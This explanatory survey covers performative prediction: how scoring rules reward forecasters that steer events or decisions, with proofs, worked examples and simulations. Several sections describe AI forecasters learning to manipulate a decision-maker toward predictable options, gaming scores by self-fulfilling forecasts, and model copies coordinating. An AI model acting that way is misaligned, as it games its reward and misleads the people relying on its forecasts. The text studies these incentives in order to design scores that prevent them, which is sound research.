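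The Brier loss then has the same two parts as before, unpredictability and a penalty for misreporting, except that the event's probability now depends on the report:

Expected loss = f(q)(1 − f(q)) + (q − f(q))²

Suppose that the only honest forecast is 60%, and that each percentage point added to the report raises the event's probability by 0.4 points. A report of q then gives the event a probability of f(q) = 0.36 + 0.4q.

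| Report | Event's chance after the report | Unpredictability | Misreporting penalty | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 | 0 | 0.240 |
| 70% | 64% | 0.230 | 0.004 | 0.234 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.218 | 0.014 | 0.232 |
| 90% | 72% | 0.202 | 0.032 | 0.234 |
| 100% | 76% | 0.182 | 0.058 | 0.240 |

A report of 80% gets the best expected score, although the event then has only a 68% chance of happening. Exaggerating makes the event more predictable, which improves the score, and up to 80% this gain grows faster than the penalty for inaccuracy. Even a forecaster who reports 100% scores no worse than an honest one.

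Small exaggerations are especially cheap. Moving the report from 60% to 61% makes the event more predictable by about 0.0008, while the penalty, being the square of a small gap, is less than 0.00004. We can find where exaggeration stops paying by setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero. If the best report lies strictly between 0% and 100%, it must satisfy

q − f(q) = slope × (q − ½)

where the slope is the number of points by which the event's probability moves for each point added to the report. In the example, both sides equal 0.12. For an honest report the left side is zero, so an honest report can be the best one only if it is exactly 50% or if the slope at that point is exactly zero.

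Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version for any twice differentiable strictly proper score, with any number of outcomes. If f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the probability is zero that an honest forecast between the extremes also has the best expected score. The draw has zero probability of producing a perfectly flat f, meaning the forecast doesn't affect the event, as with an ordinary weather forecast. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict the classical result, and it doesn't give the size of the distortion when the influence is slight.

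The direction of the distortion depends on how people respond to the forecast. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had already proved for yes/no events that strictly proper scores fail under two models of influence. When the event's probability moves towards the forecast, as in the example, the best-scoring report is too far from 50%. In the other model, a confident forecast makes the outcome less certain, as when supporters of a sure winner stay at home on election day, and the best-scoring report is too close to 50%. Chan measures honesty against the probability that the event had before the forecast, but in this second model announcing even that probability usually makes it inaccurate.

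### How large the error can be

The equation for the best-scoring report also limits how far that report can be from the event's probability. Under the Brier score, the gap is at most half the steepest slope of f, because no report is more than 50 percentage points from 50%. For example, if changing the forecast by one percentage point never changes the event's probability by more than 0.1 points, the gap is at most 5 points. The bound also holds when the best-scoring report is 0% or 100%.

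Oesterheld and colleagues derive a similar bound for all smooth strictly proper scores. The error is at most the slope of f times a ratio that depends on the score. The numerator measures how much the forecaster gains when the probabilities shift in its favour, and the denominator measures how sharply the score penalises misreporting. For the log score on a yes/no event, the bound is about 0.22 times the slope, less than half the Brier figure. In the 60% example, the best report under the log score is about 73%, which gives the event a 65% chance.

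A report can be close to the event's probability and still be far from the honest forecast, because that probability changes with the report. When the slope is below 1, the report's distance from the fixed point is at most the error divided by one minus the slope. In the Brier example, this bound is 0.12/0.6 = 0.20, which equals the distance from 60% to 80%.

That limit becomes useless as the slope approaches 1. In one of the paper's constructions, the only honest forecast is 80%, and below that point the event's probability changes almost one for one with the forecast, with a slope of 0.97. An honest forecaster has an expected Brier loss of 0.16. If the forecaster reports 0% instead, the event's probability falls to 2.4% and the expected loss falls to 0.024. The 0% forecast is wrong by less than three percentage points, but it has made an event very unlikely that would have been likely after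 the honest forecast.

### Scores with a smaller error

The ratio in the bound suggests a remedy, which is to choose a score that punishes misreporting very heavily compared with what the forecaster can gain by steering. For yes/no events, Oesterheld and colleagues show that an exponential score does this:

Score = e^(Kq) × (1/K + y − q)

Here y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, higher scores are better, and the designer chooses K. The score is strictly proper when the report does not influence the event. When it does, the best report differs from the event's probability by at most the slope divided by K, so the designer can make the error as small as they like by raising K. To keep the error within one percentage point at a slope of 0.4, K must be 40. With that K, the best report in the example is 61.7%, and the event has a 60.7% chance.

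The drawback is that the stakes vary enormously with the event's probability. With K at 40, the same small misreport lowers the expected score about 786 times as much when the probability is two thirds as when it is one half. Between probabilities of 75% and 25%, the ratio is about 485 million. Halving the permitted error doubles K, which squares these ratios. Oesterheld and colleagues remark that nobody would pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. An AI model trained on such a score might become much worse at judging probabilities near one half, since errors there would barely affect its training.

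The paper proves that under any proper score with such a guarantee, the penalty for misreporting must vary across the range of probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. This holds even away from 0% and 100%.

Chan considers audits that fine forecasters for misreporting and are more likely to catch large misreports. Adding such a fine to a strictly proper score moves the best report closer to the honest one, but the two match only in special cases, such as a probability of exactly 50%. For the 60% example, Chan's formula implies that an expected fine of 3.8 times the squared misreport would lower the best report from 80% to 61%. Paying a fixed salary instead of the score, while keeping the fine, makes honesty strictly best. But auditors would have to detect what the forecaster believed, and an organiser who could do that reliably would have little need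 for a scoring rule. Chan also notes that it is unclear how to fine an algorithm.

### Three or more outcomes

With more than two outcomes, even extreme stakes cannot guarantee an arbitrarily small error. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for three outcomes and any given limit on the slope of f, no proper score can achieve this for every f within that limit.

The proof is easiest to picture as a landscape over a triangle. Each point in the triangle gives the probabilities of three outcomes, and its height is the expected score of a forecaster who honestly reports those probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues choose a short, nearly straight stretch of a contour line, along which the height is constant. They then construct an f that shifts the event's actual probabilities uphill when the report moves sideways along this line. The forecaster loses less score from the sideways error than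 it gains from the uphill shift, so a report with a larger error beats every report with a small one. Every strictly proper score for three outcomes has a contour line where this construction works. A yes/no forecast has no such sideways direction, because its probabilities lie on a line.

The theorem proves that there is a minimum error but gives only a weak lower bound on its size. For small slopes, the bound is about 0.013 times the slope. At a slope of 0.4, it therefore rules out only guarantees tighter than about half a percentage point, measured as a straight-line distance in the triangle. The true minimum may be higher, and the errors in the paper's simulations with the Brier score were typically much larger.

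### Choosing among accurate forecasts

Even if the forecaster reports only fixed points, there may be several to choose from. For the newspaper's bank-run forecast from the opening section, Oesterheld and colleagues give the readers' response a specific form:

f(q) = q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9)

The last term is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so each of these forecasts is accurate once the newspaper publishes it. If it prints 10%, most readers leave their money in the bank, and the chance of a run is 10%. If it prints 90%, enough readers rush to withdraw their money to make the chance 90%.

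An honest forecaster has an expected Brier loss of 0.09 at 10%, 0.24 at 60% and 0.09 at 90%. It therefore has a reason to avoid 60%, but no reason to prefer a bank that will probably survive to one that will probably face a run. If it can also report inaccurate probabilities, the score favours a run. Its expected loss is lowest, at 0.054, when it reports 100%, which raises the chance of a run to 94.6%. Among low forecasts, the best is about 3%, with an expected loss of 0.078.

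All strictly proper scores create this preference for extremes. For any given report, the expected score is a straight-line function of the event's probability. Honest reporting earns the highest of these expected scores at each probability, so the graph of the honest forecaster's expected score lies below the straight line joining any two of its points. A fixed point between two others therefore always has a worse expected score than at least one of them. Removing the preference would require the honest forecaster's expected score to be the same at every probability, which is impossible for a strictly proper score.

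The exponential score has a version of the same problem, because its value for honest forecasts rises with the probability. Among the three accurate forecasts, it therefore rewards 90% the most. A mirror-image version would reward 10% the most. A designer could pick the safer version only if they knew in advance which answer to each question was dangerous. Rewording the question from "will there be a run?" to "will the bank avoid a run?" would reverse the effect.

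Boeken and colleagues propose scoring only the error, leaving out the event's unpredictability. After a report of 80% in the earlier example, the forecaster would pay (0.80 − 0.68)² = 0.0144, while an honest report of 60% would cost nothing. The difficulty is that the organiser doesn't know the 68%. If the same situation occurs n times with the same report, the organiser can use the observed frequency, r, instead:

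Estimated squared error = (r − q)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1)

The last term corrects for chance variation in the frequency. If the event happens 68 times in 100, the estimate is 0.0144 − 0.0022 = 0.0122. The estimate is exactly right on average, so the forecaster does best by reporting a fixed point. Two repetitions are enough in principle, but a forecast of a run on a particular bank can be tested only once. Under this rule, the forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all have an expected penalty of zero. This removes the incentive to push the bank to an extreme, but gives the forecaster no reason to choose the outcome that depositors would prefer.

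### Accuracy and harm

Suppose two newspaper groups each cover a hundred towns, and each town has one bank and readers who respond as in the example. One group prints a 90% chance of a bank run in every town, and the other prints 10%. Both are perfectly calibrated and have an average Brier loss of about 0.09, so an editor comparing their records would find them equally good, even though the first group's towns have about 90 bank runs and the second's have about 10.

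More detailed statistical tests don't reveal whether forecasts influenced the outcomes. Perdomo considers forecasts that pass every test comparing them with outcomes, however detailed. To anyone who sees only this data, the forecaster looks like an excellent predictor with no influence. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare performatively stable models to echo chambers, because the data these models generate never contradicts them.

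Perdomo draws a different lesson from this than Oesterheld and colleagues do. In Perdomo's main example, the event's probability is always one percentage point closer to 50% than the forecast, except that a forecast of exactly 50% produces 51%. A forecaster can be almost perfectly calibrated by randomising between 50% and a value just above it. Its expected Brier loss is about 0.25, the worst possible in this setting, whereas reporting 0% or 100% gives a loss of 0.01. Perdomo concludes that a good predictor must steer outcomes, because forecasts that merely match outcomes can leave those outcomes as unpredictable as a coin toss.

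Oesterheld and colleagues see this kind of steering as the danger. They had in mind "oracle AI", a proposed type of system that makes predictions but does not pursue goals of its own, and they would ideally want it not to consider its influence on the world at all. Their position conflicts with Perdomo's less than it seems to, since Perdomo also says that the loss should reflect people's broader goals. The Brier score does not reflect those goals. In Perdomo's example, it gives the same loss whether the forecaster makes the event nearly certain or nearly impossible, even if the event is a disaster.

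A forecaster that brings about harmful events can therefore have low loss and good calibration. So can one that has no such aim, because some training methods settle on a fixed point without selecting it for its score. To tell whether a forecast caused harm, an investigator would need to know what would have happened after a different forecast, which a record of published forecasts and their outcomes does not show.

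## Proofs about forecasts that guide a choice

People often ask for a forecast because they have a decision to make. A central bank, for example, raises interest rates when it expects too much inflation and lowers them when it expects too little. It could get its inflation forecast from professional forecasters or infer one from bond prices. Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, asked what would happen if a central bank set rates using private forecasts like these.

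Suppose the bank wants inflation of 2% and adjusts interest rates until the private forecast is 2%. The forecasters notice a rise in oil prices that will push inflation to 4% unless the bank acts, but the bank can't see this. If they forecast 4%, the bank raises rates, inflation comes out at 2% and the forecast is wrong. If they trust the bank to act and forecast 2%, the bank sees no reason to raise rates, inflation reaches 4% and the forecast is also wrong. The Money Illusion's *Mr. Bernanke*, a blog post, describes a stock-market version, in which shares rise because traders expect the Federal Reserve to act, and the Federal Reserve sees the rise and decides it doesn't need to.

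Bernanke and Woodford show that strict targeting of private forecasts is typically inconsistent with a *rational expectations equilibrium*, a state in which people's forecasts are right on average given what they know. A weaker reaction avoids the contradiction. If the bank pushes inflation down by 3 points for each point by which the forecast exceeds 2%, then a forecast of 2.5% is accurate, because the bank lowers inflation from 4% to 2.5%. The forecast now reveals the oil shock, but inflation is half a point above target.

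A stronger reaction brings inflation closer to the target but weakens the signal. If the correction is 99 points for each point by which the forecast exceeds the target, the accurate forecast is 2.02%, and a survey error of 0.1 points would trigger a correction of nearly 10 points. Bernanke and Woodford find that policies close to strict targeting are likely to have undesirable properties, and that rules based on forecasts are prone to having more than one equilibrium, much as the bank-run forecast had three fixed points.

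*Central Bank Forward Guidance and the Signal Value of Market Prices* (Morris and Shin, 2018) models a milder version of the problem. Each trader has some private information about the economy and has also heard the story about it that is popular in the market. Traders mainly want to guess what the central bank will do, which depends partly on the market and partly on the bank's own survey. The more the bank follows the market, the more each trader has to guess what other traders think, so the more they all rely on the story everyone has heard.

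In the paper's numerical example, traders give their own information a weight of 67% if the bank ignores the market, 50% if the market counts for half of the bank's decision, and 0% if the bank follows the market alone. The bank does best when the market counts for 63% of the decision. Its expected squared error is then about 0.27, compared with 1 if it relies entirely on either source.

### The reply from advocates of forecast targeting

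Advocates of inflation-forecast targeting mean a different forecast, the one the central bank makes itself. Lars Svensson's *Inflation Forecast Targeting* (1997) proposed that the bank make this forecast an explicit intermediate target. Woodford's *The Case for Forecast Targeting as a Monetary Policy Strategy* describes how several central banks do this. The bank projects the path of the economy from the interest rates it intends to set, and discusses the projections in public. If the projection shows 4% inflation, the bank changes its planned interest rates until the projection shows 2%. Adjusting the plan this way destroys no information, because the oil shock is already in the bank's model.

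The reply is compatible with the 1997 result, and Woodford is an author of both papers. Bernanke and Woodford concluded in 1997 that private forecasts may be useful to a central bank, but that the bank must ultimately rely on an explicit model of the economy.

The bank still needs data for its model, and some of the data come from markets and surveys. Morris and Shin (2005), in *Central Bank Transparency and the Signal Value of Prices*, argue that a bank learns less from markets the better it persuades traders of its own view. Bernanke had claimed in a 2004 speech that clear communication makes market prices more efficient and also brings market expectations closer to the bank's. Morris and Shin answer that communication may fail to make prices more efficient because it brings expectations closer to the bank's.

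A study found that long-term inflation expectations had stopped responding to recent inflation in five countries with inflation targets, but still responded to it in the United States and the euro area. Steady expectations help keep prices stable, but if they never move, a central bank can't use them to detect a change in the economy.

### An expert with a reason to lie

The private forecasters in these models try to be accurate. A different problem arises when a decision-maker asks an expert what would happen under each of several options and pays the expert for accuracy.

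Forecasts of this kind, called conditional forecasts, are a possible answer to the problem of performative forecasts. Hudson (2024) points out in *Joint Scoring Rules* that if a forecast affects the event only through someone's decision, assuming a particular decision removes that influence. But the decision-maker takes only one option, so nobody finds out whether the forecasts for the other options were right.

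Hudson retells an example from *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (Othman and Sandholm, 2010). Option 1 leads to the good outcome 50% of the time, and option 2 does 25% of the time. The decision-maker takes whichever option the expert rates higher, then pays the expert according to the log score of the forecast for that option.

If the expert is honest, the decision-maker takes option 1 and the expert expects a score of ln(0.5) = −0.693. Suppose the expert instead says 20% for option 1 and, truthfully, 25% for option 2. The decision-maker takes option 2, and the expert expects

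0.25 × ln(0.25) + 0.75 × ln(0.75) = −0.562

Higher scores are better, so the expert gains by lying, and the lie halves the chance of the good outcome. Nobody could detect the lie from the outcomes, because the only false forecast was about option 1, which nobody tried. Over many such decisions, the expert's scored forecasts would be perfectly calibrated.

The expert is tempted to lie because option 2 is more predictable. If option 1 worked 90% of the time, an honest forecast would have an expected score of −0.325 and the expert would have no reason to lie. An option that failed 99% of the time would tempt the expert more than either original option, because its expected score would be −0.056.

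Othman and Sandholm proved that if a decision-maker always takes the option with the best forecast, no *symmetric* score, meaning one that treats all outcomes alike, can guarantee that a single expert will forecast the best option honestly and so get it chosen. When the score depends only on the forecast for the chosen option, symmetry means that an honest expert expects the same score from an option that works 25% of the time as from one that works 75% of the time. Strict properness then makes the expected score at 50% lower than both.

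*Decision markets*, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999, have a related problem. In these markets, traders forecast the results of each option, the decision-maker takes the option with the best forecast, and the organiser cancels the trades on the rest. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) considers a market that pays each trader for improving on the previous forecast. The market's current forecast gives solar power a two-thirds chance of making a company a profit, and wind power a 40% chance. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a one-third chance.

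If this trader only corrects the solar forecast, the company invests in wind, and the trader earns nothing because the wind forecast is unchanged. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, and the trader expects to earn 2/9 of a point for the solar correction. The trader is therefore tempted to steer the company towards solar, the option whose forecast the trader can improve most, despite believing it is the worse investment.

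### Choosing at random

The lie works because nobody tests the forecast for the rejected option. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) removes this advantage by giving every option some chance of being chosen. It also divides the score by the chosen option's probability of being selected, so that a rarely tested forecast counts for more when it is tested.

Suppose the decision-maker takes the higher-rated option with a probability of 90% and the other with a probability of 10%. An honest expert in the Othman–Sandholm example then expects

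0.9 × (−0.693/0.9) + 0.1 × (−0.562/0.1) = −0.693 − 0.562 = −1.255

The probabilities cancel, so the expert gains nothing by changing them. Saying 20% for option 1 lowers the expected log score on that option by 0.223, from −0.693 to −0.916, and the total falls by the same amount.

Chen and colleagues prove that a scoring rule can make honesty about every option strictly optimal only if every option has some chance of being chosen. If the decision-maker never takes an option, two experts who disagree only about that option will expect the same score from any given report, so they cannot both expect a strictly higher score from reporting their own belief.

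To keep the forecasts honest, the decision-maker must sometimes take an option that looks worse, which in the example lowers the chance of the good outcome from 50% to 47.5%. Taking the worse option less often reduces this loss but increases the largest possible payment, because the score for an option with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being chosen is multiplied by a thousand. If the largest payment before scaling is $1,000 and the budget is $100,000, each option needs at least a 1% chance of being chosen, so the method can't handle more than 100 options.

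The decision-maker must also keep the promise to randomise after seeing the forecasts. Chen and colleagues imagine a manager who uses a decision market to choose between two software developers. The manager would sometimes have to hire the slower one, which they concede is "simply not credible behavior". The promise is even harder to keep if one option is catastrophic. Hudson adds that training an AI model this way with very small probabilities would require very large amounts of data.

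### Paying for results

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules*, the decision-maker always follows the expert's recommendation, but the expert has a stake in the result. If a share pays $1 when the outcome is good, an expert who owns shares will recommend option 1, because choosing it raises the average payout per share from 25 cents to 50.

To learn the probability as well, the decision-maker can sell the shares at a rising price. The first sliver of a share costs almost nothing, and the price climbs steadily until a buyer who has reached one full share is paying at a rate of $1 per share. The expert keeps buying until the price matches the expected value. If m is the amount bought, and y is 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one, the expert receives

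Payment = m × y − m²/2

If the recommended option works with probability p, the expected payment is highest at m = p, where it equals p²/2. That is 12.5 cents for option 1 and about 3 cents for option 2, so the expert recommends the better option and reveals its true probability.

For a yes/no outcome, this payment equals a half-dollar bonus for success minus half the Brier loss. The bonus breaks the symmetry in Othman and Sandholm's theorem, and it is large enough to outweigh the better score a forecaster could get from a predictable failure.

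With more than two outcomes, the expert reveals much less. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a payment rule can then strictly reward honesty only about which option is best and what its expected value is. A company could learn that a project is worth $1 million on average, but not whether it is certain to make $1 million or has a one-in-ten chance of making $10 million. Any reward for accuracy about other details would again favour predictable options. Suppose the best option has ten equally likely outcomes and another is certain to turn out badly. On a version of the Brier score where higher is better, an honest expert expects to score 0.1 by recommending the first and 1 by recommending the second.

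The method also works with several experts who each know different things, with some restrictions. No expert may bet against the project, since that expert would profit from bad advice. The decision-maker also cannot pay experts in proportion to how much they change the decision, so an expert whose information turns out to be useless may still be paid.

A company that wants to maximise its own value can state what it is paying for. Decision-makers with broader aims have to assign a number to every possible outcome, which Hudson considers one of the hardest parts of making AI systems do what people want. Hudson also says the method can fail if the outcome changes the decision-maker's preferences or their ability to report them honestly.

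### Making forecasters compete

Hudson's own solution keeps a symmetric score and needs no random choice, but it requires at least two forecasters. Each one forecasts the outcome of every option. After the decision-maker takes an option and sees the outcome, each forecaster receives their log score minus the average of the others', as with Metaculus's Peer score. Another strictly proper symmetric score, such as the Brier score with its sign reversed, would also work. Because the score is zero-sum, the gain from switching to an option whose outcome is easier for everyone to predict cancels out. A forecaster can do well only by being more accurate than the others about whichever option the decision-maker takes.

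In the main version, the decision-maker judges each option by the most favourable forecast anyone has given for it. The table applies this rule to the Othman–Sandholm example with two forecasters, A and B. The true probabilities are 50% for option 1 and 25% for option 2, and each pair of forecasts lists option 1 first.

| A's forecasts | B's forecasts | Option taken | A's expected score | B's expected score |
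|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 25% | 50%, 25% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 20%, 25% | 50%, 25% | 1 | −0.223 | 0.223 |
| 20%, 25% | 20%, 25% | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 50%, 90% | 50%, 90% | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 50%, 90% | 50%, 25% | 2 | −1.191 | 1.191 |

If B is honest, A loses by understating the chances of option 1. If both understate them, the decision-maker takes option 2, and A and B tie. But B could win by switching to the honest forecast. The same is true if both exaggerate the chances of option 2.

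Hudson's proof generalises this reasoning. It assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, and it concerns *equilibria*, which are sets of reports where no forecaster can gain by changing only their own.

The first step is to show that everyone's expected score in equilibrium is zero. Whichever option the decision-maker takes, honesty gives a forecaster the best possible expected log score, and so guarantees an expected score of at least zero. Since the scores add up to zero, nobody's expected score in equilibrium can be above zero either.

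Next, suppose a forecaster makes an option look better than the best option really is. The decision-maker will then take an option that at least one forecaster has exaggerated. Another forecaster could forecast that option honestly without changing the choice, because the decision-maker looks only at the most favourable forecast. That forecaster would then have a positive expected score, which the first step rules out.

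Finally, suppose one forecaster makes the best option look worse than it is. Another forecaster can report it honestly, and since no forecast is exaggerated, the decision-maker takes that option. The honest forecaster again has a positive expected score, which is impossible. So in every equilibrium, all the forecasters are honest about the best option and the decision-maker takes it.

The theorem guarantees less about the rejected options. In the example, A could give option 2 any chance between about 8% and 50% without consequences. If A went below 8%, B could claim that option 2 has slightly more than a 50% chance, get the decision-maker to take it, and still be more accurate than A.

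A decision-maker who wants honest forecasts for more options can choose among them at random. Hudson proves that with a zero-sum score, and under some technical conditions on the choice rule, the random choice needs to include only the options that the decision-maker would be willing to try if they knew the truth. By contrast, the method of Chen and colleagues would sometimes require taking a catastrophic option. Forecasters can also be made honest about every option without any random choice if the decision-maker always takes an option on which they disagree. But this rule is fragile, because a tiny error in one forecast could make the decision-maker take a terrible option.

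The options must also be specific. Hudson gives the example of a professor who asks for forecasts about nearby restaurants without saying which dish they would order. A forecaster could still steer the professor towards a cheap dish by predicting that they won't enjoy the meal. Listing every dish at every restaurant creates many more options, but the decision-maker could search a thousand of them in about ten steps by repeatedly comparing one half with the other.

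Hudson also proves a converse, that if a symmetric score and a decision rule together guarantee that the decision-maker takes the best option after honest forecasts about it, the score must be zero-sum. A designer could still change the payments in situations that never arise in equilibrium, so the theorem makes most sense for scores that reward honesty whichever option the decision-maker takes. Hudson concludes that developers are very unlikely to create these incentives by accident. The result doesn't conflict with the other two methods, since payment by results isn't symmetric and the decision-maker in Chen and colleagues' method doesn't always take the best option.

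### When forecasters know different things

The proof relies heavily on all the forecasters knowing the true probabilities. Suppose A knows them but B knows nothing and forecasts 50% for both options, and the decision-maker averages the two forecasts for each option. Hudson proves that this rule is safe for two equally informed forecasters if the decision-maker's preferences satisfy a standard consistency condition.

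If A is honest, the averages are 50% for option 1 and 37.5% for option 2. The decision-maker takes option 1, where B's guess is also right, so A's expected score is zero. If A says 20% for option 1, its average falls to 35% and the decision-maker takes option 2. There, A's forecast has an expected score of −0.562 and B's has −0.693, so A expects to gain 0.131. The same lie worked for Othman and Sandholm's single expert, and it again halves the chance of the good outcome.

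The zero-sum score removes the preference for predictable options only if the forecasters can predict each option equally well. When their knowledge differs, each prefers the option where it has the largest advantage, like the trader who steered the company towards solar power.

Private information causes a second difficulty. If the decision-maker takes an option that a forecaster thought was poor, the forecaster can infer that somebody else had a reason to rate it highly. The forecast counts only if the decision-maker takes the option, so the forecaster has a reason to allow for this inference in advance and report something other than their current belief.

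Hudson identifies unequal information as the main theoretical gap. In Hudson's small simulations, slightly different forecasts did not lead to dishonesty, but no one has yet proved how large the differences can get before they do. A proof for payment by results covers private information, but this method requires putting a value on each outcome.

### Collusion

Coordination between forecasters can help the decision-maker. Suppose ten forecasters all say 5% for option 1 and 25% for option 2, and the decision-maker averages their forecasts. If one forecaster switches to 100% for option 1, the average for that option rises to only 14.5%, too little to change the choice, so nobody gains by correcting the error alone. If nine of them switch to the honest forecast of 50% together, the average rises to 45.5%, the decision-maker takes option 1, and all nine gain while the tenth loses. Hudson proves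 that if groups can coordinate in this way, averaging leads to the best option with any number of forecasters.

The proof assumes that the forecasters care only about their own scores. If the seller of option 2 bribes both forecasters in the table to say 20% for option 1, the lie doesn't lower their scores, because two identical forecasts always tie. Either forecaster could gain 0.223 by going back to the honest forecast, but this protects the decision-maker only if the gain is worth more than the bribe and the forecasters cannot punish each other. A single expert under the random-choice method would lose 0.223 by telling the same lie, so the bribe would have to cover at least that loss.

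Hudson is less worried about unequal information when the forecasters are two copies of one AI model, which would come closest to having the same information. But copies may also be able to coordinate without communicating. The proof assumes that each forecaster treats the other's report as fixed. If each copy instead expects the other to report whatever it reports itself, it expects every forecast to tie and score zero, so the score gives it no reason to prefer an honest one.

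## Simulations with small models

The proofs about performative forecasts show what a forecaster could gain by steering events or decisions, but not how large the distortion typically is or whether a learning algorithm would find it. Researchers have studied both questions in invented worlds small enough to compute in full. These simulations can show that an incentive is enough to produce the behaviour. Because the researchers build in the incentive and choose its strength, the simulations can't show how often the behaviour arises in ordinary training.

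### The size of the error

Oesterheld and colleagues calculated the best report under the Brier score in worlds where the probabilities change linearly with the forecast. The forecaster already knows how the world responds and picks the report with the best expected score, so no learning is involved.

For yes/no events, the error depends on the strength of the response and on the honest forecast. In the earlier example, with a slope of 0.4 and an honest forecast of 60%, the best-scoring report was wrong by 12 points. With the same slope, the error is zero when the honest forecast is 50% and rises to 20 points at 67%. It then falls to 6 points at 90%, because a report cannot exceed 100%.

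The largest possible error grows with the slope until the slope reaches 0.5, where it is about 25 points, and then shrinks. But above 0.5 the best report is always 0% or 100%, so a report with a small error can still greatly change the event's probability. If the slope is 0.9 and the honest forecast is 55%, the forecaster does best to report 100%. That report is off by only 4.5 points, but it raises the event's probability from 55% to 95.5%.

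Oesterheld and colleagues then simulated events with five possible outcomes. For each simulated world, they drew five probability distributions at random. The first gives the chances of the five outcomes if the forecaster puts 100% on outcome one, the second does the same for outcome two, and so on. If the forecaster divides its probability among the outcomes, the actual chances are the corresponding weighted average of the five distributions. They generated 1,000 such worlds and dropped 52 because the calculation took more than two minutes, which left 948.

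| Distance | Average | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the best report to the resulting probabilities | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.076 | 0.138 |
| From the best report to the honest forecast | 0.152 | 0.044 | 0.092 | 0.210 |

These are straight-line distances. The average error was about 0.10, which is the distance that results from wrongly moving 7 percentage points from one outcome to another. In a quarter of the worlds, the error was equivalent to moving about 10 points or more.

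The averages depend on how the worlds were drawn. Oesterheld and colleagues' trend line implies that the steepest slope in a world averaged about 0.56, so a change in the report could typically move the probabilities more than half as far as the report moved. Most real forecasters presumably have much less influence.

The steepest slope alone correlated only weakly with the error (0.31). The location of the honest forecast had a stronger but less consistent effect. The general bound on the error was also loose, averaging about 0.50, five times the actual figure. A sharper bound, which also uses the report's distance from giving every outcome the same probability, exceeded the error by only 0.06 on average, but calculating it requires the forecaster's report.

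### Training through the decision

Hudson tested whether neural networks would learn to manipulate a decision-maker, and whether the zero-sum score from the previous section would prevent it. In the toy environment, a decision-maker chooses among eight actions, each of which can lead to any of eight outcomes. A randomly generated neural network sets the true probability of each outcome, based on the action and eight variables describing the situation. The decision-maker has randomly generated preferences over the outcomes and usually takes an action that looks good according to the forecasts.

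The forecasting networks learned by following a *gradient*, which gives the direction in which to adjust a network's parameters to improve its score fastest. The quantity to improve was

Expected score = sum over actions of (chance of taking the action × expected log score on that action)

Changing a forecast can raise this sum by improving the score on an action, or by making the decision-maker more likely to take an action that already scores well. When a network trains on past records, its gradient includes only the first effect, because the decisions have already happened. Hudson deliberately included the second effect because this was the simplest way to create performative forecasts in a toy environment. The training algorithm calculated how the forecasts influenced the decision, so the networks didn't have to learn this.

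With no safeguard, the networks became the most accurate of all on the actions taken, because their forecasts steered the decision-maker towards predictable actions. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, at which point the decision-maker's results stopped improving. The problem reinforced itself because the worse the forecast for an action was, the more the network's score gained from keeping the decision-maker away from that action, and the less it gained from correcting the forecast if the correction would make the action more attractive.

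Zero-sum training avoided this. Accuracy rose both on the chosen actions and across all actions, and the decision-maker's results kept improving. In the "exact" version of Hudson's training, each network competed against a frozen copy of itself that made identical forecasts. A second version used *dropout*, which switches off random parts of a network, to get two slightly different, competing forecasts from the same network.

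The success of the exact version follows almost directly from the formula. Identical forecasts tie on every action, so the network gains nothing by changing which action is taken. The remaining gradient is nearly the same as in ordinary training on past data. The dropout version is a better test because its two forecasts can disagree. But both come from one network with the same training, so it provides little evidence about forecasters with very different information.

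In a second experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to manipulate and tried to train them to stop. Removing the decision's effect from the gradient reduced the manipulation, and the exact zero-sum version worked about equally well. The dropout version worked faster and gave better final results, although its advantage over the exact version was not statistically significant. Hudson suggests that dropout led the decision-maker to try a wider range of actions. The results changed little when Hudson replaced the log score with the Brier score, used more than two forecasters, or first trained the networks on historical data.

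Developers would not normally run a gradient through the effect of a forecast on a decision, but Hudson lists other ways the behaviour could arise. A model might compare possible forecasts internally and output the one with the best expected score. A model trained only on historical data might generalise badly when it is later used in a setting where it has information that it can influence the outcome. Developers might also stop using gradients to build powerful models. Market competition or another selection process might favour forecasters whose influence improved their scores.

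### Selecting among learners

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) that selection can have this effect even when each learner's own training ignores the future. Auto-induced distributional shift means changes that an algorithm causes in its own data. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" from a learner if the learner would not learn to act on it however long it trained, and "revealed" if it would.

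In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers each round, both zero on average, and its loss is the squared error. The best prediction for the current round is zero for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round, and so perfectly predictable. Predicting just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current loss on average and removes the first number's variance from the next one, so it lowers the total loss whenever that variance is above about 0.25.

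A learner trained by ordinary gradient descent predicted zero for both, because each update considered only the current round. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel and, after a fixed number of rounds, replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%. It also randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often made the false prediction. They were still scored on squared error, but the selection favoured learners that had made their own next round easier. A company that deploys several forecasting models and keeps those with the best records selects in a similar way.

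The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current round's reward by ½. But a learner that always defects gets −½ every round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Krueger and colleagues set the learners to maximise only the current reward, so a learner that worked as intended would defect. Cooperating is like giving up some accuracy today to make tomorrow's events easier to predict.

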